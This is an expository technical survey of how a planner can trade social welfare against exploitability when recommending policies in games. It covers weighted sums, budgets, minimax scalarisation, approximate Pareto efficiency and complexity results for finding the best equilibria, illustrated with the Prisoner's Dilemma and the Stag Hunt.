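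Evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced policies. If λ1 runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, with λ2 = 1 − λ1, four of the nine pairs of weights lead to mutual cooperation and one leads to mutual defection. De Weer and colleagues found similar clusters and gaps when designing load-bearing structures. Depending on the shape of the frontier, the clusters and gaps occurred with evenly spaced budgets as well as with weights.

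Ceyhan notes that weights are hard to interpret because their effect depends on the objectives' scales and units. Their effect also depends on the number of players. If ten pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma side by side, total welfare is ten times as high, but the largest gain is unchanged. With λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 10, the best policy is for everyone to defect when there is one pair, but to cooperate with probability 5/6 when there are ten. A budget of 0.1 gives a cooperation probability of 0.37 in both cases. Measuring welfare per player removes this distortion. More generally, De Weer and colleagues first optimise each objective separately and use the results to put both on a similar scale.

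A large weight is also a poor substitute for an absolute priority. Ceyhan tested a system in which a language model turns a user's requests into optimisation problems. In a problem about assigning delivery orders to couriers, the user repeatedly asked for less delay, meaning the least possible, but the system translated these requests into weighted sums. It matched the user's intention only when the user explicitly asked for lexicographic optimisation, which optimises one objective completely before considering the next.

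Putting stability ahead of welfare in this way gives the best equilibrium. Guo and colleagues prove for their large-population model that, under suitable conditions, weighted solutions approach the best equilibrium as λ1 ÷ λ2 falls to zero. As the ratio grows without limit, they approach the least exploitable of the policies with the highest welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, r only needs to reach 6 for the solution to be an exact equilibrium, but a planner wouldn't usually know that threshold in advance.

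A weighted sum makes most sense when the planner knows how much welfare to trade for a unit of exploitability, for instance because each unit leads to a known loss. It also avoids a constraint on exploitability, but the problem may still be hard. Guo and colleagues point out that exploitability is generally neither smooth nor convex, so an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps can stall or stop at a policy that is only locally best.

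### The larger of two shortfalls

Let W* be the highest welfare that any policy can achieve. The weighted sum is equivalent to minimising λ2 × E(x) + λ1 × (W* − W(x)), because W* is a constant. The minimax formulation uses the same two terms but minimises the larger of them:

minimise max{λ2 × E(x), λ1 × (W* − W(x))}.

The minimax formulation is a form of Chebyshev scalarisation. In the three-policy example, W* is 1, so with both weights equal to 1 the larger shortfall is 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 1 for C. Minimising the larger shortfall therefore selects B, which no weighted sum can do.

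The same approach works for any efficient policy that has some exploitability and less than the highest welfare. Setting λ2 to 1 divided by the policy's exploitability, and λ1 to 1 divided by its welfare shortfall, makes both terms equal 1. Any policy with a lower score would have to be better on both objectives, which is impossible if the chosen policy is efficient. Setting one weight to zero and breaking ties in favour of the other objective reaches each end of the frontier. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses a Chebyshev formulation because it can reach parts of the frontier that a weighted sum would miss. Emmerich and Deutz caution that this formulation can return a policy that ties on one objective and is worse on the other, so it needs a small extra term, as the budget does.

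Liu and colleagues reach the minimax form through their work on groups. If all n players switched together to the best available plan, their average gain would be (W* − W(x)) ÷ n. Minimising the larger of this gain and the most any player could gain by deviating alone therefore balances welfare against stability. When the Prisoner's Dilemma players randomise independently and the two gains have equal weight, the solution is for each to cooperate with probability one half. Each could then gain 0.15 by defecting alone, and the pair could gain an average of 0.15 by moving to mutual cooperation.

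A planner can also replace zero exploitability and W* with more realistic targets. Suppose the aim is an exploitability of 0.1 and a welfare of 1, and missing either target by the same amount is equally bad. The problem is then to

minimise max{E(x) − 0.1, 1 − W(x)}.

If the players act independently, they can't meet both targets. The best compromise is for each player to cooperate with probability 0.54, which gives an exploitability of 0.167 and a welfare of 0.933, missing each target by about 0.067. Optimizing a weighted sum of the two objectives can't find this policy, because it lies in one of the gaps that method leaves.

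Targets are useful when the planner knows what would be desirable but not what is possible. Targets that are too ambitious still produce a compromise, whereas a budget that is too strict may leave no admissible policy. De Weer and colleagues make this point about an equivalent method, the Pascoletti–Serafini scalarisation. But the compromise may be more exploitable than players will tolerate. If that limit is firm, the planner should use a budget.

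### Randomising between whole plans

If the planner can coordinate the players, B is no longer efficient in the three-policy example. The planner can toss a coin and use A for heads and C for tails, with players deciding whether to take part before they know the result. Expected welfare is the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for B. Exploitability is also at most the average of 0 and 1, because a player who commits to a fixed departure gains the average of what they would gain from it under A and under C, and neither gain can exceed that policy's exploitability. The coin toss therefore has higher welfare than B and at least as low an exploitability.

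The same argument applies to any two plans and any probabilities, so a coordinated frontier can't fall below the straight line between two of its points. Independent play doesn't allow this mixing, because a shared coin makes one player's action depend on the other's. For example, the coin toss that decided who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma mixes the one-sided policy with its mirror image, so exactly one player cooperates each time. If the players toss separate coins, both cooperate in a quarter of cases and both defect in another quarter, which lowers welfare and raises exploitability.

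As with that coin toss, the benefit depends on players committing before they know the result. If they can wait for the result, a player in the three-policy example could gain 1 whenever the coin selects C.

Even with coordination, a weighted sum may not directly give the planner the desired compromise. When the frontier is a straight line, almost every choice of weights selects one of its ends, as *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) illustrates. The exception is the ratio of weights that matches the line's slope, which gives every point on the line the same score. A planner who wants a point in between can limit one objective and optimise the other, or compute the two ends and randomise between them.

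## What an approximately Pareto-efficient policy guarantees

Solvers for these combined problems usually stop slightly short of the exact optimum. The policy they return may not be Pareto-efficient, so the planner needs to know how much better another policy could be. Guo and colleagues use a definition of approximate efficiency that has one tolerance for welfare and another for exploitability. Some very poor policies satisfy this definition, but a policy that nearly optimizes the weighted sum also satisfies a stronger condition that excludes them.

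### The definition and its history

A policy x is (ε1, ε2)-Pareto-efficient if there is no policy y with

W(y) ≥ W(x) + ε1 and E(y) ≤ E(x) − ε2,

where at least one of the two inequalities is strict. Setting both tolerances to zero gives ordinary Pareto efficiency.

For example, suppose the row player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability one half and the column player always defects. Welfare is 0.7 and exploitability is 0.1. If both players instead cooperate with probability one third, welfare is about 0.756 and exploitability is about 0.089. The first policy is therefore not (0.05, 0.01)-Pareto-efficient. It is (0.1, 0.01)-Pareto-efficient, because no policy with exploitability of 0.09 or less has welfare of 0.8.

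Approximate Pareto efficiency is older than its use in games. *On approximate efficiency in multiobjective programming* (Gutiérrez, Jiménez and Novo, 2006) traces it to Kutateladze, who in 1979 fixed a minimum improvement for all the objectives together and accepted any option that no other option beats by that much. *Cone characterizations of approximate solutions in real-vector optimization* (Engau and Wiecek, 2005) credits Loridan with bringing the idea into multi-objective programming in 1984. *Approximations for Pareto and Proper Pareto solutions and their KKT conditions* (2019) writes out Loridan's notion with a separate tolerance for each objective. With welfare and exploitability as the objectives, this is the condition above. Guo and colleagues present their definition as a generalisation of ε-Pareto efficiency. *Epsilon-Pareto Optimality for Nondifferentiable Multiobjective Programming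 via Penalty-Function* (Jen-Chwan Liu, 1996) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for ε-Pareto efficiency.

D. J. White proposed six more definitions in *Epsilon efficiency* (1986), after showing that some solution methods don't meet a seemingly natural standard. Under that standard, every computed option should have nearly the same objective values as some efficient option, and every efficient option should have a computed option close to it.

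### One policy or the whole frontier

The (ε1, ε2) definition applies to a single policy. To show decision-makers the full range of compromises, a planner needs a set of policies that comes close to every point on the frontier. *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2000) defines such a set, called an ε-approximate Pareto curve. For every possible solution, the set contains one that is at least as good in all objectives to within a factor of 1 + ε.

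They prove that a reasonably small set of this kind always exists. The proof divides the space of objective values into boxes whose upper and lower limits differ by a factor of 1 + ε, then keeps one efficient solution from each box that contains any. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but it is manageable for two. *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (Diakonikolas and Yannakakis, 2008) shows that for a broad class of two-objective problems, an efficient algorithm can find a set at most twice as large as the smallest possible one.

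Papadimitriou and Yannakakis assume that all objective values are positive, but exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Any multiple of zero is zero, so a tolerance expressed as a factor allows no error there. The planner can require one objective to be matched exactly, as in the sets studied in *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (2019), or can use fixed amounts instead of factors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with independent play, four policies are enough to come within 0.1 of every attainable welfare while adding at most 0.05 to exploitability. In these policies, both players cooperate with probability 0.2, 0.44, 0.67 or 0.9.

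Mutual defection is exactly Pareto-efficient in the same game, but decision-makers who saw only that policy would learn nothing about the other compromises. A claim that a policy is approximately efficient is therefore no evidence that the planner has explored the frontier.

### Two blind spots

Under independent play, exploitability is never negative. If x has an exploitability below ε2, another policy would need negative exploitability to improve on it by ε2. Every policy with an exploitability below ε2 therefore satisfies the definition, whatever its welfare. (Exploitability can be negative when a planner coordinates play, but then every policy less than ε2 above the lowest attainable value satisfies the definition.)

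Welfare also has an upper limit, W*. If x's welfare is above W* − ε1, no policy can increase welfare by ε1, so x satisfies the definition no matter how exploitable it is.

A Stag Hunt illustrates the first blind spot. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 1. A hunter who chooses hare gets 0.5 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, since a hunter who switched to stag alone would drop from 0.5 to 0.

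To illustrate the second blind spot, suppose the hunters can also go after a different stag on the first hunter's land, where the first hunter keeps all the meat. If both go, the first gets 2 and the second gets nothing, so the second could gain 0.5 by hunting hare instead. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, as before.

| Recommendation | Social welfare | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
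| **Both hunt the shared stag** | 2 | 0 |
| **Both hunt hare** | 1 | 0 |
| **Both hunt the first hunter's stag** | 2 | 0.5 |

The planner should clearly recommend the shared stag. But hunting hare is (ε1, ε2)-Pareto-efficient whenever ε2 is positive, and hunting the first hunter's stag is whenever ε1 is positive, even if the other parameter is zero.

Smaller tolerances don't solve this problem. Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that the set of options satisfying Kutateladze's definition is "sometimes too big". As the tolerance shrinks to zero, approximately efficient options can converge to one that is far from any efficient option and is only weakly efficient, meaning that no other option is strictly better on every objective. Every Nash equilibrium is weakly efficient in the planner's problem because no policy has lower exploitability, so even the worst equilibrium satisfies the definition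 for every pair of positive tolerances.

The first blind spot can also affect policies whose exploitability is well above ε2. This can happen when a slightly tighter limit on exploitability sharply reduces the best achievable welfare, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector receives 0.61. If both players cooperate with a probability of about 0.053, exploitability is 0.01, the same as under mutual cooperation, but welfare is only about a third as high. With ε2 = 0.001, only policies with exploitability of at most 0.009 can disqualify this one, and none of them has noticeably higher welfare. The low-welfare policy is therefore (0.01, 0.001)-Pareto-efficient, although its exploitability is ten times ε2.

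### A stronger guarantee from the weighted sum

Suppose the planner maximises λ1 × W − λ2 × E, with both weights positive, and the software returns a policy x whose score is within ε of the highest possible. Then for every policy y,

λ1 × [W(y) − W(x)] + λ2 × [E(x) − E(y)] ≤ ε.

If y is at least as stable as x, the second term is zero or more. The first term is then at most ε, so

W(y) − W(x) ≤ ε ÷ λ1.

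No policy at least as stable as x exceeds x's welfare by more than ε/λ1. By the same argument, no policy with at least as much welfare as x has exploitability more than ε/λ2 below x's.

When both hunters hunt hare, their policy scores λ1. This is λ1 below the highest possible score, 2λ1, which they get by both hunting the shared stag. The software can therefore return the hare equilibrium only if ε is at least λ1. Hunting the first hunter's stag scores 0.5λ2 below the highest score, so the software can return it only if ε is at least 0.5λ2. With both weights equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, any policy the software returns must have a welfare of at least 1.9 and an exploitability of at most 0.1.

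The same inequality implies that x is (ε1, ε2)-Pareto-efficient with ε1 = ε/λ1 and ε2 = ε/λ2. Otherwise, some policy y would have at least ε/λ1 more welfare than x and at least ε/λ2 less exploitability, and would exceed at least one of these margins. The left-hand side would then be more than 2ε, which contradicts the inequality.

This argument leaves half the allowance unused. In the simplified case that Guo and colleagues work through, their proof in fact rules out joint improvements of half that size, ε/(2λ1) and ε/(2λ2). The split need not be equal either. For any fraction a between 0 and 1, x is also

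(aε/λ1, (1 − a)ε/λ2)-Pareto-efficient.

Setting a to 1 makes x (ε/λ1, 0)-Pareto-efficient, which includes the stronger guarantee on welfare. The planner can therefore keep the original definition and avoid its first blind spot by setting ε2 to zero. Setting a to 0 likewise avoids the second blind spot, and a policy with a near-optimal weighted sum satisfies both versions. Guo and colleagues' theorem gives only the (ε/λ1, ε/λ2) version, for a method that approximates exploitability with penalty terms.

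Specialists in multi-objective optimisation had already proposed stricter definitions for similar reasons. Gutiérrez and colleagues describe one that Helbig introduced in 1992. With the planner's weights, it requires that

λ1 × (rise in welfare) + λ2 × (fall in exploitability) ≤ ε

for every policy that is at least as good as x on both objectives. The hare equilibrium fails this condition when ε is below λ1, because moving to the shared stag raises welfare by 1 without raising exploitability. Gutiérrez and colleagues prove that near-optimal weighted sums satisfy this and several related definitions, provided that all the weights are positive.

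An exploitability budget can provide the stronger guarantee on welfare too. Suppose x is within the budget and its welfare is within δ of the highest the budget allows. Every policy at least as stable as x is also within the budget, so none has over δ more welfare than x. But numerical software often violates constraints slightly. If x exceeds the budget by η, the comparison covers only policies less exploitable than x by at least η, and the first blind spot returns. The planner can avoid this by giving the software a slightly tighter budget than the real one, then comparing the result with policies at the exploitability it actually reached.

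### What to report and how to set the tolerances

A planner should report three numbers: the policy's welfare, its exploitability, and the most extra welfare that any equally stable policy could have. The first two are necessary because an efficient policy, such as mutual cooperation in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, can still be too exploitable to use. If low exploitability matters more than a small gain in welfare, the planner should also report how much less exploitable a policy with the same welfare could be.

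The welfare tolerance ε1 should be in the same units as welfare. If welfare is the sum of payoffs to 1,000 advertisers and an average loss of five cents is acceptable, ε1 is $50. If the welfare measure has no natural units, the planner can compare the tolerance with the difference in welfare between the best equilibrium and the optimum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this difference is 0.8, so a tolerance of 0.1 is an eighth of the most the planner could gain by accepting some exploitability.

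The software's tolerance, ε, can only be interpreted together with the weights. If ε is 0.01 and λ1 is 0.5, an equally stable policy could have up to 0.02 more welfare. If λ1 is 0.1, it could have up to 0.1 more. So a planner who shifts weight towards stability needs a smaller ε to keep the same guarantee on welfare. To prove that weighted solutions approach the best equilibrium, Guo and colleagues therefore let ε shrink to zero while keeping λ1 above a fixed positive level.

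Guo and colleagues suggest first choosing the tolerances ε1 for welfare and ε2 for exploitability, then setting λ1 = ε/ε1 and λ2 = ε/ε2. The resulting policy meets both tolerances, but this method also fixes the ratio of the weights, λ2/λ1, at ε1/ε2, so the choice of numerical accuracy can change which policy is recommended. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tolerances of 0.1 for welfare and 0.01 for exploitability give a ratio of 10, for which the best policy is mutual defection. Swapping the tolerances gives a ratio of 0.1, and the best policy becomes mutual cooperation. It is better to choose the weights first, according to how much welfare a unit of exploitability is worth, and then set ε to the smaller of λ1 × ε1 and λ2 × ε2.

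The planner also has to show that x is within ε of the best possible score. An algorithm may stop improving at a policy that is only locally best, so stopping doesn't show this. The hare equilibrium is one such policy. If the hunters start hunting stag with a small probability, welfare falls, and exploitability can't fall because it is already zero. An algorithm that starts there and takes small steps will stay there, even though its score is λ1 below the maximum.

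A rough bound is available whenever the planner knows the highest possible welfare, which in a one-round game is the largest total in the payoff table. Under independent play, no policy can score more than λ1 × W*, so the shortfall of x is at most

λ1 × [W* − W(x)] + λ2 × E(x).

For the hare equilibrium, this gives exactly λ1. But the bound can be far too pessimistic in games where stability and welfare conflict. With λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 3, the best policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to cooperate with probability 0.3. Its true shortfall is zero, but the bound is 0.71, nearly as large as the difference in welfare between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. To get a useful guarantee in such a game, the planner needs a tighter bound on the best combined score.

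## Which versions of the problem can be computed

For large games, a planner may be unable to get a tight bound on the best combined score, because many versions of the problem have no known fast algorithm. In a two-player game given as a table of payoffs, finding the highest welfare takes one pass through the table. Finding a policy with zero exploitability is much harder, and finding the best such policy is probably harder still.

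Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the running time grows with the size of the input. Let N be the number of actions available to each player. If N is 1,000, then N² steps (polynomial time) is a million, N^(log₂ N) steps (quasi-polynomial time) is about 10^30, and 2^N steps (exponential time) is about 10^301. An algorithm is usually called "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time.

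### NP-hardness and PPAD-hardness

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". In 3SAT, a standard example, the input is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false meets all of them. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial algorithm for it would give a polynomial algorithm for everything in NP. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, an efficient way to rewrite any instance of a known NP-hard problem, such as 3SAT, as an instance of the new one. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial algorithms, but nobody has proved it.

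A Nash equilibrium always exists, so NP-hardness is a poor fit for the task of finding any equilibrium. The class PPAD covers problems of this kind. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) defines it using a problem called End-of-the-Line, which can be pictured as a huge network of one-way streets. Each junction has at most one street in and one street out, and two short programs compute the next junction and the previous one. Given a junction where a line of streets starts, the task is to find another junction where a line starts or ends. One must exist because the network is finite, but following the line could take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for End-of-the-Line. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players.

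### The equilibrium with the highest welfare

A planner with an exploitability budget of zero needs the equilibrium with the highest welfare. The answer to "is there an equilibrium with a welfare of at least 10?" can be no, so NP-hardness applies again. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that questions of this kind are NP-hard for two-player games. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) recounts that Conitzer and Sandholm (2008) extended the list and showed that some of the problems are hard even to approximate.

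Many of these proofs use cliques, which are sets of points in a network where every pair is linked. Each player picks a point, and both do well if their points are linked. Extra actions let a player profit when the other concentrates on too few points, so the players can sustain the high payoff only by spreading their choices over a large clique, and finding a large clique is NP-hard. Kothari and Mehta, in *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash*, prove that the problem stays hard even with a small error tolerance, of order 1/N². If the network has a clique of the required size, the game has an equilibrium with a certain payoff. If not, every well-supported approximate equilibrium at that tolerance has a noticeably lower payoff.

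Small games are still manageable. Suppose the row player uses exactly the actions in a set S and the column player exactly those in T. Let a and b be the two players' equilibrium payoffs. The best equilibrium of this kind solves

maximise a + b

subject to two sets of conditions. Every row must earn at most a against the column player's policy, with equality for rows in S. Every column must earn at most b against the row player's policy, with equality for columns in T. All of these conditions are linear in the probabilities and payoffs, so standard software solves the problem quickly, and the planner can repeat it for every S and T. (The software can allow some actions in S and T to have zero probability, because the result is still an equilibrium.) With ten actions each, there are about a million cases. With 30 actions each, there are about 10^18.

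This method doesn't extend directly to a positive budget. When a player can use slightly inferior actions, their expected payoff depends on products of the two players' probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear.

### Searching over small samples

A planner who accepts a fixed tolerance can use an algorithm that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta published in 2003. For any policy in a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, each player's mixed strategy can be replaced with one that picks uniformly from a sample of actions drawn from it. If each sample contains on the order of log N ÷ ε² actions, every action probably has nearly the same expected payoff under the new policy as under the original. The new policy's exploitability and welfare are then also within about ε of the original's.

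The algorithm can try every possible pair of samples without knowing the original policy, because at least one pair must work. This takes N^(O(log N ÷ ε²)) steps, where O hides a constant factor. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014), in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, point out that the search comes close to every approximate equilibrium, not just one. A planner can therefore record the best welfare at each level of exploitability and get the whole exploitability-welfare frontier, with a small error in both objectives.

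Quasi-polynomial time is still impractical here. Even ignoring the hidden constant, with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, each sample would contain several hundred actions, and each player would have more than 10^400 possible samples. The result matters mainly because it makes NP-hardness unlikely for a fixed tolerance, since an NP-hard problem with a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm would give every problem in NP one too. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

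### Evidence from planted cliques

The first evidence came from random networks. If each pair of N points is linked with probability one half, the largest clique (a set of points that are all linked to each other) usually has about 2 log N points. A larger clique can be planted by choosing a bigger set of points at random and adding all the missing links between them. The planted clique problem is to find this set, or at least to detect that a clique was planted.

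Polynomial-time algorithms can find a clique planted in a random graph of N points when the clique has on the order of √N points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for much smaller cliques. Hazan and Krauthgamer showed that, for some fixed ε, an efficient algorithm for finding an ε-equilibrium with welfare within ε of the best equilibrium could be used to find a planted clique of only 5 log N points. Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2013) extended the result to larger tolerances and to other properties a planner might want.

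The weakness of this evidence is its assumption that random instances are hard. Braverman and colleagues note that random instances of hard problems are often easy. Still, no one has refuted the assumption so far, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) uses a version of it to construct an encryption scheme.

### From 3SAT to a game

Braverman and colleagues replaced the assumption about random networks with one about the hardest instances of 3SAT. Their reduction has four steps:

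1. Rewrite the formula as constraints on pairs of variables, so that either all the constraints can hold together or only a small fraction can.
2. Turn the constraints into a quiz for two partners who can't communicate. A referee asks each partner for the value of one variable in a constraint, and they win if their answers satisfy it.
3. Make the two questions independent by asking each partner about a random group of variables. If the formula has s variables, groups of about √s are large enough that some constraint probably links the two groups, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday.
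4. Turn the quiz into a game between the partners, with an added zero-sum part that gives them a reason to choose the questions almost uniformly.

Each answer in the third step lists about √s values, so the game has roughly 2^√s actions. If the formula has a solution, the game has an equilibrium with an average payoff of 1. If it doesn't, every approximate equilibrium within a fixed tolerance has a much lower average payoff. A polynomial-time algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium with a nearly optimal average payoff would therefore solve 3SAT in roughly 2^√s steps.

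The same argument applies to the weighted sum. If exploitability has enough weight, exceeding the tolerance lowers the score by more than any possible gain in welfare can raise it. A policy with a nearly optimal score then shows whether the high-welfare equilibrium exists, so changing the scalarisation doesn't avoid the difficulty.

Braverman and colleagues turned the reduction into a lower bound by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3SAT takes at least 2^(cs) steps for some constant c above zero. They concluded that finding a nearly best approximate equilibrium takes about N^(log N) steps, which matches the sampling algorithm's running time. Deligkas and colleagues corrected the exponent to (log N)^(1−o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows. They also proved a slightly stronger bound that covers much larger tolerances, up to almost 1/8 when payoffs run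 from 0 to 1. They obtained similar bounds for deciding whether some approximate equilibrium gives both players at least a certain payoff, which a planner who measures welfare by the worst-off player would need to know.

### What the refutation of ETH changed

ETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released algorithms that solve 3SAT in

2^(O(s × log log s ÷ √log s))

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than s, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. OpenAI's result came with a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that also refutes ETH, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a simpler proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. The practical effect is negligible. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

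The lower bounds of Braverman and colleagues and of Deligkas and colleagues were therefore proved under an assumption that has failed. But their reductions are still valid. Because these reductions turn formulas into games and not the reverse, a faster 3SAT algorithm doesn't give a faster way to find equilibria. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't mean that its "implications are false". A polynomial-time algorithm for a nearly best approximate equilibrium would still be a major surprise, because it would solve 3SAT in about 2^√s steps, far fewer than the new algorithms need.

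Researchers quickly looked for a weaker assumption to replace ETH. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Manurangsi revised the lower bound for a network problem in *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016), using the assumption that 3SAT can't be solved in 2^(s^(1−c)) steps for any constant c above zero. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that this assumption is equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent eventually exceeds s^k for every fixed k below 1.

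Brunner and colleagues also prove a general theorem for transferring lower bounds to the weaker assumption. Their examples don't include equilibria, but the theorem appears to cover them. The games in question have about N = 2^√s actions, so s is about (log N)². Suppose an algorithm found a nearly best approximate equilibrium in

N^((log N)^(1−c)) = 2^((log N)^(2−c))

steps. It would solve 3SAT in about 2^(s^(1−c/2)) steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. The quasi-polynomial lower bound therefore survives with only a small loss in the exponent, and the tolerance of almost 1/8 is unchanged because it comes from the reduction. The loss does erase the small advantage in the exponent that Deligkas and colleagues had over the earlier bound.

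### Finding any approximate equilibrium

A planner might ignore welfare and ask only for low exploitability. Aviad Rubinstein studied this problem in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* under a separate assumption called ETH for PPAD, which is the conjecture that End-of-the-Line takes time exponential in the size of the two programs that define it, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If the conjecture holds, finding any ε-equilibrium takes N^((log N)^(1−o(1))) steps for some small fixed ε.

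The new 3SAT algorithms don't contradict this assumption because, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, it already allows for savings as small as those algorithms achieve. The assumption is still unproved, and a larger improvement in 3SAT algorithms could threaten it, because a computer can rewrite End-of-the-Line as a satisfiability problem of similar size.

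Finding an approximate equilibrium with good welfare is at least as hard as finding any approximate equilibrium. As Deligkas and colleagues note, Rubinstein's result therefore makes the earlier bound of Braverman and colleagues almost redundant for anyone who accepts his assumption. Rubinstein's result doesn't replace the bound of Deligkas and colleagues, because it applies only to tolerances orders of magnitude smaller than 1/8.

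Golowich (2026) shows in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that when ε shrinks as the game grows, the factor of 1/ε² in the exponent of the sampling algorithm's running time is close to unavoidable. His proof assumes ETH for PPAD and a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD, which OpenAI has since proved, according to Deng and colleagues (2026). Deng and colleagues also show, assuming ETH for PPAD, that for any fixed ε below 1, even one close to 1, there is a number of players for which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. This remains true if a fixed fraction of the players, however close to 1, may gain more than ε by deviating.

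Kothari and Mehta avoid unproved assumptions by considering a restricted class of algorithms. These algorithms first solve a sum-of-squares relaxation, an easier problem whose solutions pass some of the tests that a real equilibrium would pass. Stricter tests take longer. The algorithms then use only the relaxed solution, not the payoff table, to propose candidate policies for an oracle to check. For some fixed tolerance ε, they need either quasi-polynomial time for the relaxation or a quasi-polynomial number of candidates. For tolerances of order 1/N⁴ or smaller, the time or number of candidates needed is exponential. The class includes the sampling algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, and the result would hold even if ETH were refuted. An algorithm that used the payoff table in another way could still be faster.

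### Coordinated play in games with many players

If a planner can coordinate the players and has a full payoff table, the best coarse correlated equilibrium is the solution to a linear programme, and a computer can find it in time polynomial in the size of the table. But the table grows exponentially with the number of players. With 30 players and two actions each, it has more than a billion cells. If payoffs come from separate interactions between pairs of players, 3,480 numbers are enough to describe the same game. An efficient algorithm for large games has to work from a compact description like this.

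Finding the best plan is NP-hard in such games, even when stability and welfare don't conflict. Suppose each player joins one of two teams and gets a payoff of 1 for every neighbour on the other team. Welfare is then twice the number of links between the teams. The division with the most such links is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who gained by switching teams would create a division with even more. No coordinated plan can have higher welfare, so this division is also a best coarse correlated equilibrium. But finding it means solving Max-Cut, which is NP-hard. Raising the exploitability budget doesn't make the problem easier, because the best policy stays the same.

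Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) showed that some correlated equilibrium is easy to compute in many compactly described games, but the best one is often NP-hard to find. Barman and Ligett (2015) proved that in general it is NP-hard to find even a coarse correlated equilibrium with higher welfare than the worst one. Liu and colleagues report that maximising welfare over coarse correlated equilibria is NP-hard in compactly described games.

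These results do not depend on ETH, so they still stand. A 2026 lower bound for games with low treewidth, meaning that the network of interactions resembles a tree, assumed the strong form of ETH, which concerns versions of 3SAT with longer conditions and was refuted along with ETH. The bound is now unproven, but nobody has shown it to be false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers several treewidth bounds for network problems from a different assumption, so a partial replacement may be possible. His bounds rule out running times that are effectively subexponential in the treewidth, whereas bounds based on the strong form of ETH typically also fixed the base of the exponential.

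### Problems with efficient algorithms

Polynomial-time algorithms can find approximate equilibria in two-player games if the tolerance is large enough. Deng and colleagues report that the best one finds an equilibrium with an exploitability of about 0.31 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński showed how to turn any such algorithm into one that also guarantees at least a constant fraction of the optimal welfare, still in polynomial time, for any slightly larger tolerance. They also proved that every two-player game has a policy with an exploitability of at most 0.5 and at least 91% of the highest possible welfare.

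These tolerances are probably too large for most planners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can gain at most 0.4 by abandoning mutual cooperation, so a tolerance of 0.31 is more than three quarters of that gain. However, these are worst-case guarantees, and an algorithm may do much better on a particular game.

Some games are easier to solve because of their structure. In a two-player zero-sum game, every policy has the same welfare, so the planner only has to find an equilibrium, which it can do by solving a linear programme. If all players have the same payoff and the planner has the full table, the cell with the highest payoff is both the optimum and an equilibrium. The team game is also easy when the network has no cycles with an odd number of links. The planner can put one player on the first team, that player's neighbours on the second, and so on, until every link joins opposite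 teams.

Barman and Ligett give an efficient algorithm that finds approximate correlated equilibria with nearly optimal welfare in a broader class called aggregative games. In these games, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and a summary of everybody's actions, such as the total amount that firms produce.

| Setting | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Two players, best exact equilibrium** | NP-hard (Gilboa and Zemel; Conitzer and Sandholm) | P ≠ NP, to rule out a polynomial algorithm |
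| **Two players, nearly best approximate equilibrium** | As hard as finding a small planted clique (Hazan and Krauthgamer; Austrin and colleagues) | Planted cliques are hard to find; still open |
| **Same problem, tolerance up to almost 1/8** | Quasi-polynomial time needed (Braverman and colleagues for small tolerances; Deligkas and colleagues) | ETH, now refuted; the Satisfiability Hypothesis appears to suffice |
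| **Two players, any approximate equilibrium with a very small tolerance** | Quasi-polynomial time needed (Rubinstein) | ETH for PPAD; still open |
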